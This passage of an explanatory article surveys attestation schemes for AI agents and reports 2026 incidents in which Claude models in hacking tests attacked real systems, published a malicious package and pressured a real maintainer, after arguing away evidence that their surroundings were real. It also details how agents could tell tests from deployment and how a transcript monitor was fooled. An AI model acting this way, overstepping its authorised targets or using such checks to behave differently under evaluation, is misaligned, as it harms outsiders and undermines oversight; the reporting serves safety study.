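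Jin and colleagues tested the checks by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the signed document, or the reply. The checks caught all 210 attempts. The isolated environment made the agent noticeably slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Isolated environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for unsafe content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the replies in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
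| Checking facts by web search | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the replies in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document adds another tenth of a second, and the user can check it in five milliseconds. The price rises from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour because the isolated environment has to keep the guardrail's whole operating system and software in memory, which requires a larger server.

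Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". The guardrail for unsafe content caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so a harmful reply can come with a valid proof. A malicious developer can also study the published guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. An agent that can run commands inside the isolated environment may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text prompts. The signed document covers the code that calls the models but not the models, which run elsewhere.

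The attestation is weaker in a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, where the agent requests the signed document through a tool and the hash covers only the reply. The document therefore doesn't show which question the agent was answering. In the printed example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 into a new cryptocurrency, and the agent assures him that the document contains its exact reply. But after the word "No", the reply begins "You should not put the entire", while the attested text has "Do not put the whole". The advice is the same, but the document doesn't cover the wording the user received.

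### Records of what an agent did

A reviewer may want to know, months later, whether the operator ran the model it submitted for audit. An ordinary log of the agent's actions can't settle this, because the operator's own software writes it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to one kept by an aircraft's crew and proposes pairing it with the equivalent of a sealed flight recorder.

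The log, which he calls an action evidence package, records each action, who authorised it, the tool calls and the outcome. To tie an outcome to a machine, the system hashes it, combines the hash with a fresh nonce from the verifier, and has a TPM include the result in its signed quote. One of the TPM's registers holds a measurement of the model. Sokolov tried four cases:

| What he presented | Result |
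|---|---|
| The correct state with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model measurement | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected |

A reviewer also uses the log to decide whether somebody authorised the action. Sokolov finds the combination of "authorised" and "contested" most interesting, where the log shows no problems but the hardware shows a different model from the one the operator named.

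The experiment used only software, with an emulator in place of the TPM, a made-up tag in place of the model's hash, and an invented record in place of a real agent's actions. The verifier, a short program Sokolov wrote, compared the nonces, which the TPM schemes in Veraison failed to do. The results show that the binding works as a protocol but provide no evidence about real hardware. A reviewer also usually can't confirm an output by rerunning the model, because the same input may produce a different answer.

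### Evidence before an action

Evidence collected afterwards doesn't bring back a deleted table. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, therefore takes away the agent's power to perform dangerous actions on its own and makes it a courier for other people's signed statements. Suppose the agent wants to install a new version of a company's software:

1. It declares this intent to a central hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the statements it needs.
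2. It visits the company's testing system, code-review system and security scanner. Each one signs its findings together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures with keys it already holds, and rejects the request if a statement is missing, has expired or carries another identifier.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule, such as requiring that all tests passed, at least two people approved the change and the scanner found no serious weaknesses. If the statements satisfy the rule, the hub installs the software or gives the agent a signed permission for that action alone.

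The identifier works like a nonce, so the agent can't reuse last week's test results. The expiry time limits how old a statement can be, but the fact it describes may still change before it expires. Salfeld-Nebgen also admits that a signature doesn't make a statement true, and that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted actions. He offers a proof of concept with worked examples but no measurements.

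This design also helps when an agent mistakes a live system for a test. If the agent tries to install untested software there, the live hub will block the installation because the required statements are missing. But the company has to decide beforehand which actions need these statements.

### Checks on an agent's build and behaviour

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because language models are unpredictable. In November 2026, one group of researchers proposed a way for organisations to check what another organisation's agent is, and another proposed a way to monitor what an agent does.

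*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) covers requests that one organisation's agent sends to another's. The sender's organisation signs a list of the agent's approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions). Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the list. The report comes from the sender's host, so a dishonest host can report the approved values whatever the agent is running.

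Nguyen and Husain's results come from a simulation that ran in a single process and used plain comparisons instead of signed reports. The comparison raised the share of model swaps stopped from 0% to 100%, as expected when a changed value is compared with the original. It covered the first agent to receive a request, not the sender. The software that checks senders is a separate package, which they did not use in these experiments.

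*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on scientific computing clusters. AEGIS gives each job a profile of the files, network addresses and tools it may use. A program on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. If the agent goes outside the job's profile, the verifier can have the cluster slow down or stop the job.

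On one real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, with a median delay of about half a second. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The researchers tested false alarms and larger numbers of agents with a controlled test program instead of a working cluster. "Attestation" also has a looser meaning here, because the signed summary comes from the cluster's own monitoring software, and the researchers assume that the attacker doesn't control that software.

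### Who receives the proof

All of these systems address their evidence to somebody other than the agent's language model:

| System | What the evidence is about | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_HEE | The program that controls an account | The account's followers |
| Omega | The platform, model, agent, input and result | The user |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The guardrail that screened a reply | The user |
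| Sokolov's action records | The machine and model behind an outcome | A later reviewer |
| Salfeld-Nebgen's hub | The conditions for an action | The hub |
| ATI | An agent's identity and configuration | The receiving organisation's software |
| AEGIS | An agent's use of files, tools and the network | The cluster's verifier |

In Omega, a user can send a nonce and request an attestation report, but the functions listed for agents include no such request. An agent can ask which tools it has, and each input is labeled as coming from a user or another agent, but the agent has to trust Omega about both. Omega is also designed to measure the outside tools an agent uses, which can expose an impostor but not a test copy that runs the same software.

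The Proof-of-Guardrail agent can request a signed document, but only to pass it on to the user. The agent receives a line of text such as "tee_verified: true", which a host without an isolated environment could also supply. Even a genuine document describes the program around the agent, not the person asking the questions.

Salfeld-Nebgen's courier comes closest to receiving evidence about its surroundings, because it carries statements about the outside world. But a tester can run a hub, a code-review system and a scanner with keys of their own. The resulting statements could even be true, because the tests may pass on a copied system.

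If the isolation works, a sealed environment like TEE_HEE's prevents the host from tampering with an agent's keys or signature checks, so the agent can examine evidence safely. To tell whether it is deployed or being tested, the agent still needs evidence from outside the environment that would look different in a test.

ATI's checks do not provide that. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, agents presented certificates with real signatures and passed the identity checks, although their eight organisations existed only inside one running program.

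## 2025 and 2026: agents that took the real internet for a test

An agent without such evidence must judge its situation from what it sees, and it often starts with the wrong date in mind. A developer trains a language model on text collected up to a training cutoff date, then spends months testing the model before releasing it. Customers may use it for another year or more. Suppose the text ends in August 2025 and an operator uses the model in the agent of 4 December 2026. Everything the model learned in training is then at least 15 months old, and if nothing in its input gives the date, its guess will probably be too early. The training text also contains little about the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about any month for years afterwards.

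A sensible model would expect people to use it some time after its training cutoff, so a date in 2026 would not surprise it. Some Claude models have failed to do this. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops them, published an example from a simulated test in which the environment gave the date as 1 August 2026. The model wrote, "If this were real internet in reality (2025), the cert dates would be 2025". The website certificates evidently matched the stated date, but the model was so sure the year was 2025 that it took them as a sign of forgery.

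The example comes from a set of 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, such as arguing away a rule or a sign that a target is real. Anthropic ran each scenario five times per model and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Claude models from 2025, such as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, had median scores of about 5 to 7, while two of the newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had medians of 1. The scores cover every kind of biased reasoning, so they don't show how often a model got the year wrong.

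Models also have some reason to suspect a test. Developers train agents largely on imitation websites and applications, where mistakes harm nobody, and Anthropic thinks this may lead its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model called Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning correctly that it was only in a sandbox.

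### Seven runs on the open internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

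Every run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a secret (the "flag") on another machine in a fictional company's network. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

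| Model | Runs | What it took the real systems for | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
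| An internal research model | 1 | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it within an hour. The other models got into outside systems directly, mostly by simple means such as using exposed passwords.

### What the agents took as evidence

Mythos 5 correctly suspected early on that it was on the real internet. At its 81st action, it noted that the check against automated sign-ups on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack on outsiders and "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation. It cited the date on the systems, which was in 2026, and the fact that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for the websites.

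The authorities and the date were both genuine. Authorities regularly replace the certificates they sign with, so Mythos 5 may not have recognised those of 2026 because they were newer than its training text. If so, both of its reasons for suspecting forgery came from the same limit in its knowledge, though it treated them as separate signs.

Even a truly unfamiliar authority would have been weak evidence, since it could have belonged to a company's intercepting proxy. When Anthropic's researchers interrupted a copy of Mythos 5's run at action 81 and asked how likely it was that the target was real, its answer was 5%. It cited a fake certificate chain and a simulated clock, and the 5% allowed for the possibility of an inspecting proxy.

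After that, it interpreted new evidence to fit its conclusion. When it found many real domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

The internal research model looked into the question much more thoroughly. Its target was a machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while searching for it the model reached the internet. It then spent about 50,000 tokens, the length of a short book, on testing whether this internet was real. Among its findings were these:

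- A root certificate on its machine exactly matched the fingerprint that people publish for the genuine one.
- Online services presented genuine certificates.
- A well-known public storage area was missing.
- A request that had succeeded earlier now failed, and the error came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real connection through a proxy.

The argument about speed is unsound. Light travels about 31,000 kilometres through optical fibre in 0.155 seconds, so even if the request needed five round trips, the server could have been 3,000 kilometres away. Many servers are much closer than that to the cloud machines that contact them.

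The model was right not to treat the matching fingerprint as proof, because root certificates are public and anyone building a replica could copy one into it. The services' certificates were better evidence, provided the services also signed with the matching private keys, which a tester would not normally have. The model suggested that somebody was intercepting its connections, but in later questioning one copy of it admitted that it had no evidence of this.

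At action 627, the model wrote that the whole test might be running in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA", which could explain everything it had seen. The main argument against this is the effort of building such a replica. Somebody would have had to copy a large part of the internet, including companies that had nothing to do with the exercise, rather than just the few sites it needed. The model adopted the idea anyway. When it found other live machines near its missing target, it decided they were targets for other competitors and attacked them.

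### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether the models could read the evidence correctly. It showed each piece, without the rest of the run, to a separate copy of the same model and asked the copy to judge whether the piece came from a real or simulated system.

| Judgement | Mythos 5 | Research model, while testing the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Real, according to the separate copies | 79% | 66% |
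| Real, according to the model during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Simulated, according to the model during the run | 72% | 38% |
| Ambiguous, according to the model during the run | not reported | 24% |
| No position taken during the run | 27% | 7% |

For Mythos 5, the 1% amounts to three cases, and in one of them it changed its mind at the next action.

Part of this difference is reasonable. During the run, each model had read a prompt that ruled out internet access, and a model that trusts such a prompt should need more evidence to conclude that the internet is real. The separate copies had no such reason for doubt, and were answering a direct question instead of working on a task.

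But enough contrary evidence should outweigh a false statement in a prompt. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each real-looking result is only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent results bring the odds to about even, and twenty make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely as a simulation. Mythos 5's results were not fully independent, since a good replica would get many things right at once, but it saw hundreds of them and hardly changed its assessment.

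When Anthropic replayed the period in which the research model tested the internet, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation, so its original conclusion was not just bad luck. The researchers then told the model that it had accepted signs of a simulation at face value while explaining away signs of a real internet. The model admitted at least some bias in every reply, admitted it fully in 60%, and went on to conclude in 28% that the environment was real. When asked about its own run, Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time.

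Mythos 5's view also changed during its run in a way the evidence can't explain. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%. The system then replaced the long record of the run with a summary to save space, and the figure dropped almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After a second summary, it rose to between 30% and 40%. The model therefore acknowledged the risk least often when it was doing the most harm, and its answers depended partly on what the summaries kept.

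Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not see (27% of answers, compared with 13% ordinarily).

### Changing what the agent saw

Anthropic also edited the record of the run at two points and let Mythos 5 continue for five turns from each. At action 58, the model was only exploring, and at action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added signs that the systems were either real or fake, such as genuine or false certificate details.

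At action 67, signs of a real system raised from about 11% to 88% the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real. The signs made no significant difference to its actions, and it took steps outside the exercise about 45% of the time whether the added signs were real, fake or absent. At action 58 it took such steps in 74% to 89% of continuations, again with no clear effect from the signs. In one continuation it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

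Mythos 5's behaviour did change when the researchers added a single line at the top of a tool's output stating that the machine at the other end was a live host on the public internet, not an emulation or a replica. The model then never tried to publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

It is good that Mythos 5 stopped, but its reason was poor. It seems to have responded to how explicit the message was, with little regard for how hard it would be to forge. Any host can produce a line of text, so the message was far easier to fake than a certificate that verifies. A host could just as easily produce a line saying that the machine is a replica, and the false statement in the original prompt had much the same effect.

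Explicit messages also wore off quickly. In another experiment, a user message reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The researchers varied how many turns of the model's own work came between the reminder and the point where they checked whether it had stopped:

| Turns since the reminder | Continuations in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
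| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the research model and in Opus 4.7.

### Stopping, and being able to stop

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but later replays made this look more like luck. The researchers restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But a model that has reasoned its way to continuing once may well do so every time, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

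When the researchers replaced the company's real name with an invented one, the model never backed off. It always backed off when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

In another replay, the research model saw only unambiguous evidence of a real internet while it was testing whether the internet was real. It read the evidence correctly and never engaged the real targets. But instead of giving up the task, it always began to search for other targets that might be simulated, which could eventually lead it to make the same mistake about a different company.

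Giving the model a way to end the task helped most. The researchers changed the instructions to say that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, the model could quit with a certain command, without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. When runs started at the point where the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time, but when they started while it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The exit works best early, and it is especially useful because the model can take it without first finding out whether the internet is real.

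The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to use such an exit after it accidentally made its own target unreachable and realised that the task was now impossible. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that it tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software stopped it. It then broke into an outsider's machine that it believed was part of the exercise. It never described its surroundings as simulated, and only 1% of its reasoning steps mentioned that it might be attacking somebody unrelated.

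### An agent that knew the company was real

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the company's website and users as real. When researchers asked it during the attack whether the company was real and operating, it said yes 89% of the time and was unsure the rest of the time. But 75% of the time it also said it had permission to access the system. The explanation it favoured most was that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers.

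The agent already believed that the company was real, so further evidence of this had no effect. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of replays of the unedited record, and in 67% when the researchers added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the agent only read from the system. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

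Even perfect proof that it was on the live internet would therefore not have stopped Opus 4.7. The missing information was who had authorized the attack, and its reasoning mentioned ownership or permission in just 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had given permission, and whether this covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no permission.

### From false belief to biased reasoning

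In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a failure of test equipment and operations than to a failure of alignment, the fit between the models' behaviour and their developers' intentions. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, which led them, "arguably reasonably", to treat real systems as simulated. On this reading, the models were doing what their task required, based on false information.

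In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, which meant continuing to try to complete the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5.

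The September reading fits the evidence better. A model with an honest false belief should change its actions when its belief changes, but the certificate details changed only what Mythos 5 wrote, not what it did. Mythos 5 could also recognise most of the same evidence as real when it had no plan to protect. The false prompt still matters, because without it the models would have had less reason to think of a simulation.

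It is much less certain whether Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real while its written reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic investigated this with two tools meant to read a model's internal state. One generates plain-language descriptions of that state, and it found a signal for "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called its environment simulated. The other looked for internal traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps", which appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, partly because the first tool can generate false descriptions. Some descriptions that appear to show rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing", may also just summarise the model's written argument that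 its surroundings are fake.

The other methods have limits too. A model's written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects its decisions, and its answers depend on how questions are worded. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the results of each command, so the environment differed somewhat from the original run. The replays also began in the middle of an attack, when the model was already inclined to continue. Other language models did most of the classifying, and people could not check all of their decisions. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Considerable error would not erase the difference between 79% and 1%, but it might change the 5.5% figure.

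Anthropic was investigating its own products, so outside evidence is valuable. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation initially set to last eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report covers the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

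### A British test with the internet switched on

Some outside evidence comes from a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests on 28 July, after its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network.

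In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project on GitHub and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. This time the model got the date right. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as writing, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". Even so, it then appears to have decided that the developers were characters in the exercise.

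Anthropic also replayed this run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the 83% fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's notes, before the attack began, to warn it that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

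AISI had switched the internet on deliberately, so a hidden connection can't explain what happened there. This is further evidence against the July reading, at least for Mythos 5. AISI was more cautious about the model's beliefs. Its technical paper, in a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

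### Testing the repair in a simulation

Anthropic found no single cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, but it regrets its choice of which version to release. It had trained two versions, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other, which its employees found more usable. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. The copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

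Newer models also seem to behave better. Anthropic built mock capture-the-flag exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

These figures are hard to interpret, because in every harmful run the model had expressed a belief that something around it was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. Everything was simulated, and another language model had written the messages from these people. A model that noticed this was reasoning well, at least until it decided that harmful actions were therefore acceptable. To measure biased reasoning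 properly, Anthropic would need a test so realistic that even a careful model would mistake it for a deployment.

An agent's mistake about its surroundings can also mislead the software that supervises it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage or reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the explanation that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

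## 2026: what an agent can check about its own deployment

Mythos 5 mistook a real date for a false one partly because the date didn't fit what the model remembered from training. An agent could instead check the date against outside evidence. Different methods of getting such evidence can help it establish the order of events, how much time has passed, the date, or whether the deployment is real.

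The table below assumes that the agent can trust its own calculations. A host that controls these calculations can defeat every method by changing the result, so the fifth column lists only the other attacks a hostile host could make.

| Method | What it can establish | Root of trust | Precision | What a hostile host can do | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport's counters | Numbers that fit the order of events | Every machine follows the rules | No dates | Send a false number | Order |
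| Linked timestamps with a printed value | Order of records, and a latest-time bound | The hash function and the newspaper | A week, for Surety's printed value | Hold back the newest paper | Order, date |
| Signed token | Latest-time bound on a record, earliest-time bound on the present | The authority's key, clock and honesty | About a second | Delay the reply or supply an old one | Date, sometimes order |
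| OpenTimestamps proof | Latest-time bound on a record | Honest majority of mining power | Two or three hours | Keep the proof incomplete | Date |
| Recent Bitcoin headers | Earliest-time bound on the present | The amount of work the agent expects | About two hours | Hold back newer headers | Date |
| Random beacon | Earliest-time bound on the present | The beacon's members | Three seconds, for drand's faster network | Hold back newer values | Date |
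| Delay proof | Minimum time elapsed | An assumption about the fastest machine | Uncertain by a factor of 20 or more | Finish early and present the proof late | Duration |
| Roughtime or NTS reply | Both bounds on the present, given a stopwatch | The servers' keys and honesty | Seconds or less, plus the wait | Delay the reply | Date |
| Website's TLS handshake | The holder of the site's key answered after the request | Certificate authorities | Months, from the certificate's dates | Relay the connection | Date, part of deployment |
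| Timed checksum | A program is running unaltered | Exact knowledge of the hardware | Does not give the date | Use a faster machine | Part of deployment |
| TPM quote or report from an isolated environment | A machine loaded certain software | The manufacturer | Does not give the date | Relay a report, or run the same software in a test | Part of deployment |
| Inspecting the machine from inside | Some imitations have flaws | Knowledge of real machines | Does not give the date | Correct the flaws | None reliably |

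Website certificates, timed checksums and attestation reports give an agent evidence only about the names or software of the servers around it, and a test server can have the same name and software as a real one.

### A sealed replica with a false date

One of Anthropic's research models explained away everything it saw by supposing it was in a sealed replica of the internet with a false, future date. The agent of 4 December 2026 could check whether it is in such a replica. Suppose its training text ends in August 2025, the true date is 1 October 2025, and a tester has built a replica in which every clock shows 4 December 2026.

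The agent only needs to prove that it is 4 December or later to refute the false date, which requires neither a stopwatch nor a nonce. The agent needs a signed answer to its own nonce to show that the replica isn't sealed, because somebody outside must have received the nonce to sign it.

An agent can check the date by sending a nonce to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token with the time. If the token is dated 18:30 on 4 December 2026, a tester could have faked this only by stealing the authority's key or persuading it to sign a false date.

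Block headers don't depend on any company's key. If the agent remembers a Bitcoin header from the end of August 2025, it can ask for the roughly 66,000 that should follow by December 2026. A tester in October 2025 pretending that it was December 2026 would have genuine headers for only the first month and would need to forge about 62,000 more. At the difficulty and price of December 2026, that would cost about $10 billion.

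The tester could cheat more cheaply by spacing out the false dates, which would cut the difficulty to a quarter every 2,016 blocks and bring the total cost below half a billion dollars. The agent therefore has to add up the work in the chain as well as read the dates. Even a genuine chain would not show that the replica is connected to the outside world, since a tester could have downloaded the headers in December 2026 and sealed the replica afterwards.

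A delay proof is the weakest of these methods here. An honest prover would have had to start the computation in August 2025, from a beacon value the agent knows, and run it until December 2026. If the prover used a desktop computer like Fabrot's, a tester with chips like the Peffers team's could do the same 15 months of squaring in about 22 days and have a false proof ready by 1 October. If the prover also used those chips, the tester would need a machine about 15 times as fast.

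A fresh set of Roughtime replies would be the best evidence of the current time. If the agent queries several independent servers and they all sign times within a few seconds of 18:30 on 4 December, a tester could have faked the date only by corrupting every server.

But all of these checks would also succeed in a test run on 4 December 2026 with a copy of the company's database and a connection to the actual time servers. Testers seldom have a reason to falsify the date, so ruling out a future-dated replica hardly changes the probability of a deployment. If the agent starts with a 50% probability of a deployment, 49% of a test with the correct date, and 1% of a future-dated replica, ruling out the replica raises the probability of a deployment to 50/99, or about 50.5%.

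A missing answer is weak evidence as well, since many companies block unusual network traffic on their live systems.

### Who chooses the nonce

These checks are much less convincing on an ordinary server. The agent needs an unpredictable nonce to show that an answer is fresh, but a language model has no independent source of randomness. The model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and other software chooses one using random numbers. A host that controls those numbers can predict the nonce by running the same model from the same starting point.

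The host can then get a time server's reply to that nonce in advance and deliver it later, as can happen when a virtual machine is restored from a saved copy. This would not help the October 2025 tester, because an honest server would not sign a future date even if it had the nonce.

Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, cite an earlier proof that a model able to compute a cryptographic function doesn't need an outside source of randomness. This could help the model against an observer who sees only its messages, but a host that knows the model's weights and everything it has read can repeat the calculation.

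An isolated environment with its own random number generator would be a better solution, provided the host can't alter the generator's output. Omega avoids the problem by having the user send the nonce from her own computer. That protects the user, but the agent would have to trust her choice of nonce.

### Who runs the check

An agent usually can't verify a signature by reading it. It calls a tool to do the calculation and reads the result, which might be just the word "valid". If the tool belongs to the host, the host can return that word even if the signature is invalid.

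A signature from the tool would not help if the host also holds the signing key. Nguyen and Husain similarly point out that signing the checks in their simulation would add nothing, because no separate, untrusted party takes the measurements.

Tretyakov's *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* proposes putting text into a signed package with information about its origin. A separate program checks the signature against a list of trusted keys before the text reaches the model. This could stop an outsider from passing off instructions on a web page as the operator's. But the party that runs the program and chooses the trusted keys can still deceive the model.

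Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, a 2025 essay by Lukas Finnveden, considers this problem as part of a plan for making believable promises to AI systems. A developer could teach a model a public key and sign its promises with the matching private key. Finnveden knew of no scheme that would let a language model check the signature without a tool. He guessed that protecting the tool from tampering would be about as hard as protecting an unsigned password.

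Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) raises the same objection to having a model use a tool to compare a string of text with a published hash, because the developer could falsify the tool's answer.

An agent often has two hosts. The developer's servers run the model, while the operator's machine runs the tools. A model that could check signatures itself would be much safer from a dishonest operator, because the operator can't change its weights. This ability would add no protection against the developer, who can change the weights.

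### A check inside the model

Some theoretical evidence suggests that a neural network could do such a check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a paper about ways to hide behaviour in a network, includes a design for verifying signatures with four layers of calculation. The design uses a lattice-based signature scheme, in which checking a signature amounts to checking several linear equations modulo a power of two. The network receives the bits of the message and the signature and calculates whether every equation holds.

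This design is very different from a language model that reads a signature in a web page. It uses sine functions, which ordinary language models don't use in these calculations, and it receives individual bits instead of pieces of text. It also doesn't verify signatures made with the schemes that time servers and website certificates use today.

Domunco and colleagues studied hash functions, which the agent would need for Merkle trees and block headers. They converted hash functions into circuits of simple yes-or-no calculations and worked out how to fit those circuits into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For one block of input to Keccak, the family that includes the SHA-3 standard, they found

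depth = 6 × rounds + 2

width = 11 × 25 × w

where depth is the number of layers, width is the number of calculations in the widest layer, and w is the number of bits in each word of the function's internal state. Standard SHA-3 has 24 rounds and 64-bit words, so the formulas give a depth of 146 and a width of 17,600.

Large language models typically have roughly a hundred layers, so with this design they could not compute even one hash in a single pass. A path of 20 hashes in a Merkle tree would need about 3,000 layers. A different circuit might need fewer, and a model can spread the calculation over many passes by writing down intermediate results. But the model would have to get thousands of bits exactly right, because one mistake makes the answer wrong, and anyone who can edit its notes can alter the calculation.

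Domunco and colleagues tested their circuits on toy versions of the hash functions and did not train a model to implement them. One of their two mappings also assumes a simplified form of attention (the mechanism that moves information between pieces of text) that a standard transformer can't reproduce exactly. Their results make a built-in check plausible for a network designed for it, but they don't show that any current agent can do one reliably.

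### Keys, copies and shared code

A model that could do the calculation would still need the right public key. It might have memorised a key from its training text, but companies replace keys, and a key that first appeared after the training cutoff has to reach the agent through its host. If the company signed its new key with the old one, the agent can check that signature, provided it has memorised the old key exactly. Otherwise, an unfamiliar key could be a forgery or an ordinary replacement, as with the certificate authorities that Mythos 5 didn't recognise.

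Bitcoin is easier in this respect because the agent needs only a remembered block and an idea of how much work should follow it. However, the 66,000 headers in the replica example come to 5.3 megabytes, so the agent would almost certainly leave the calculation to a tool.

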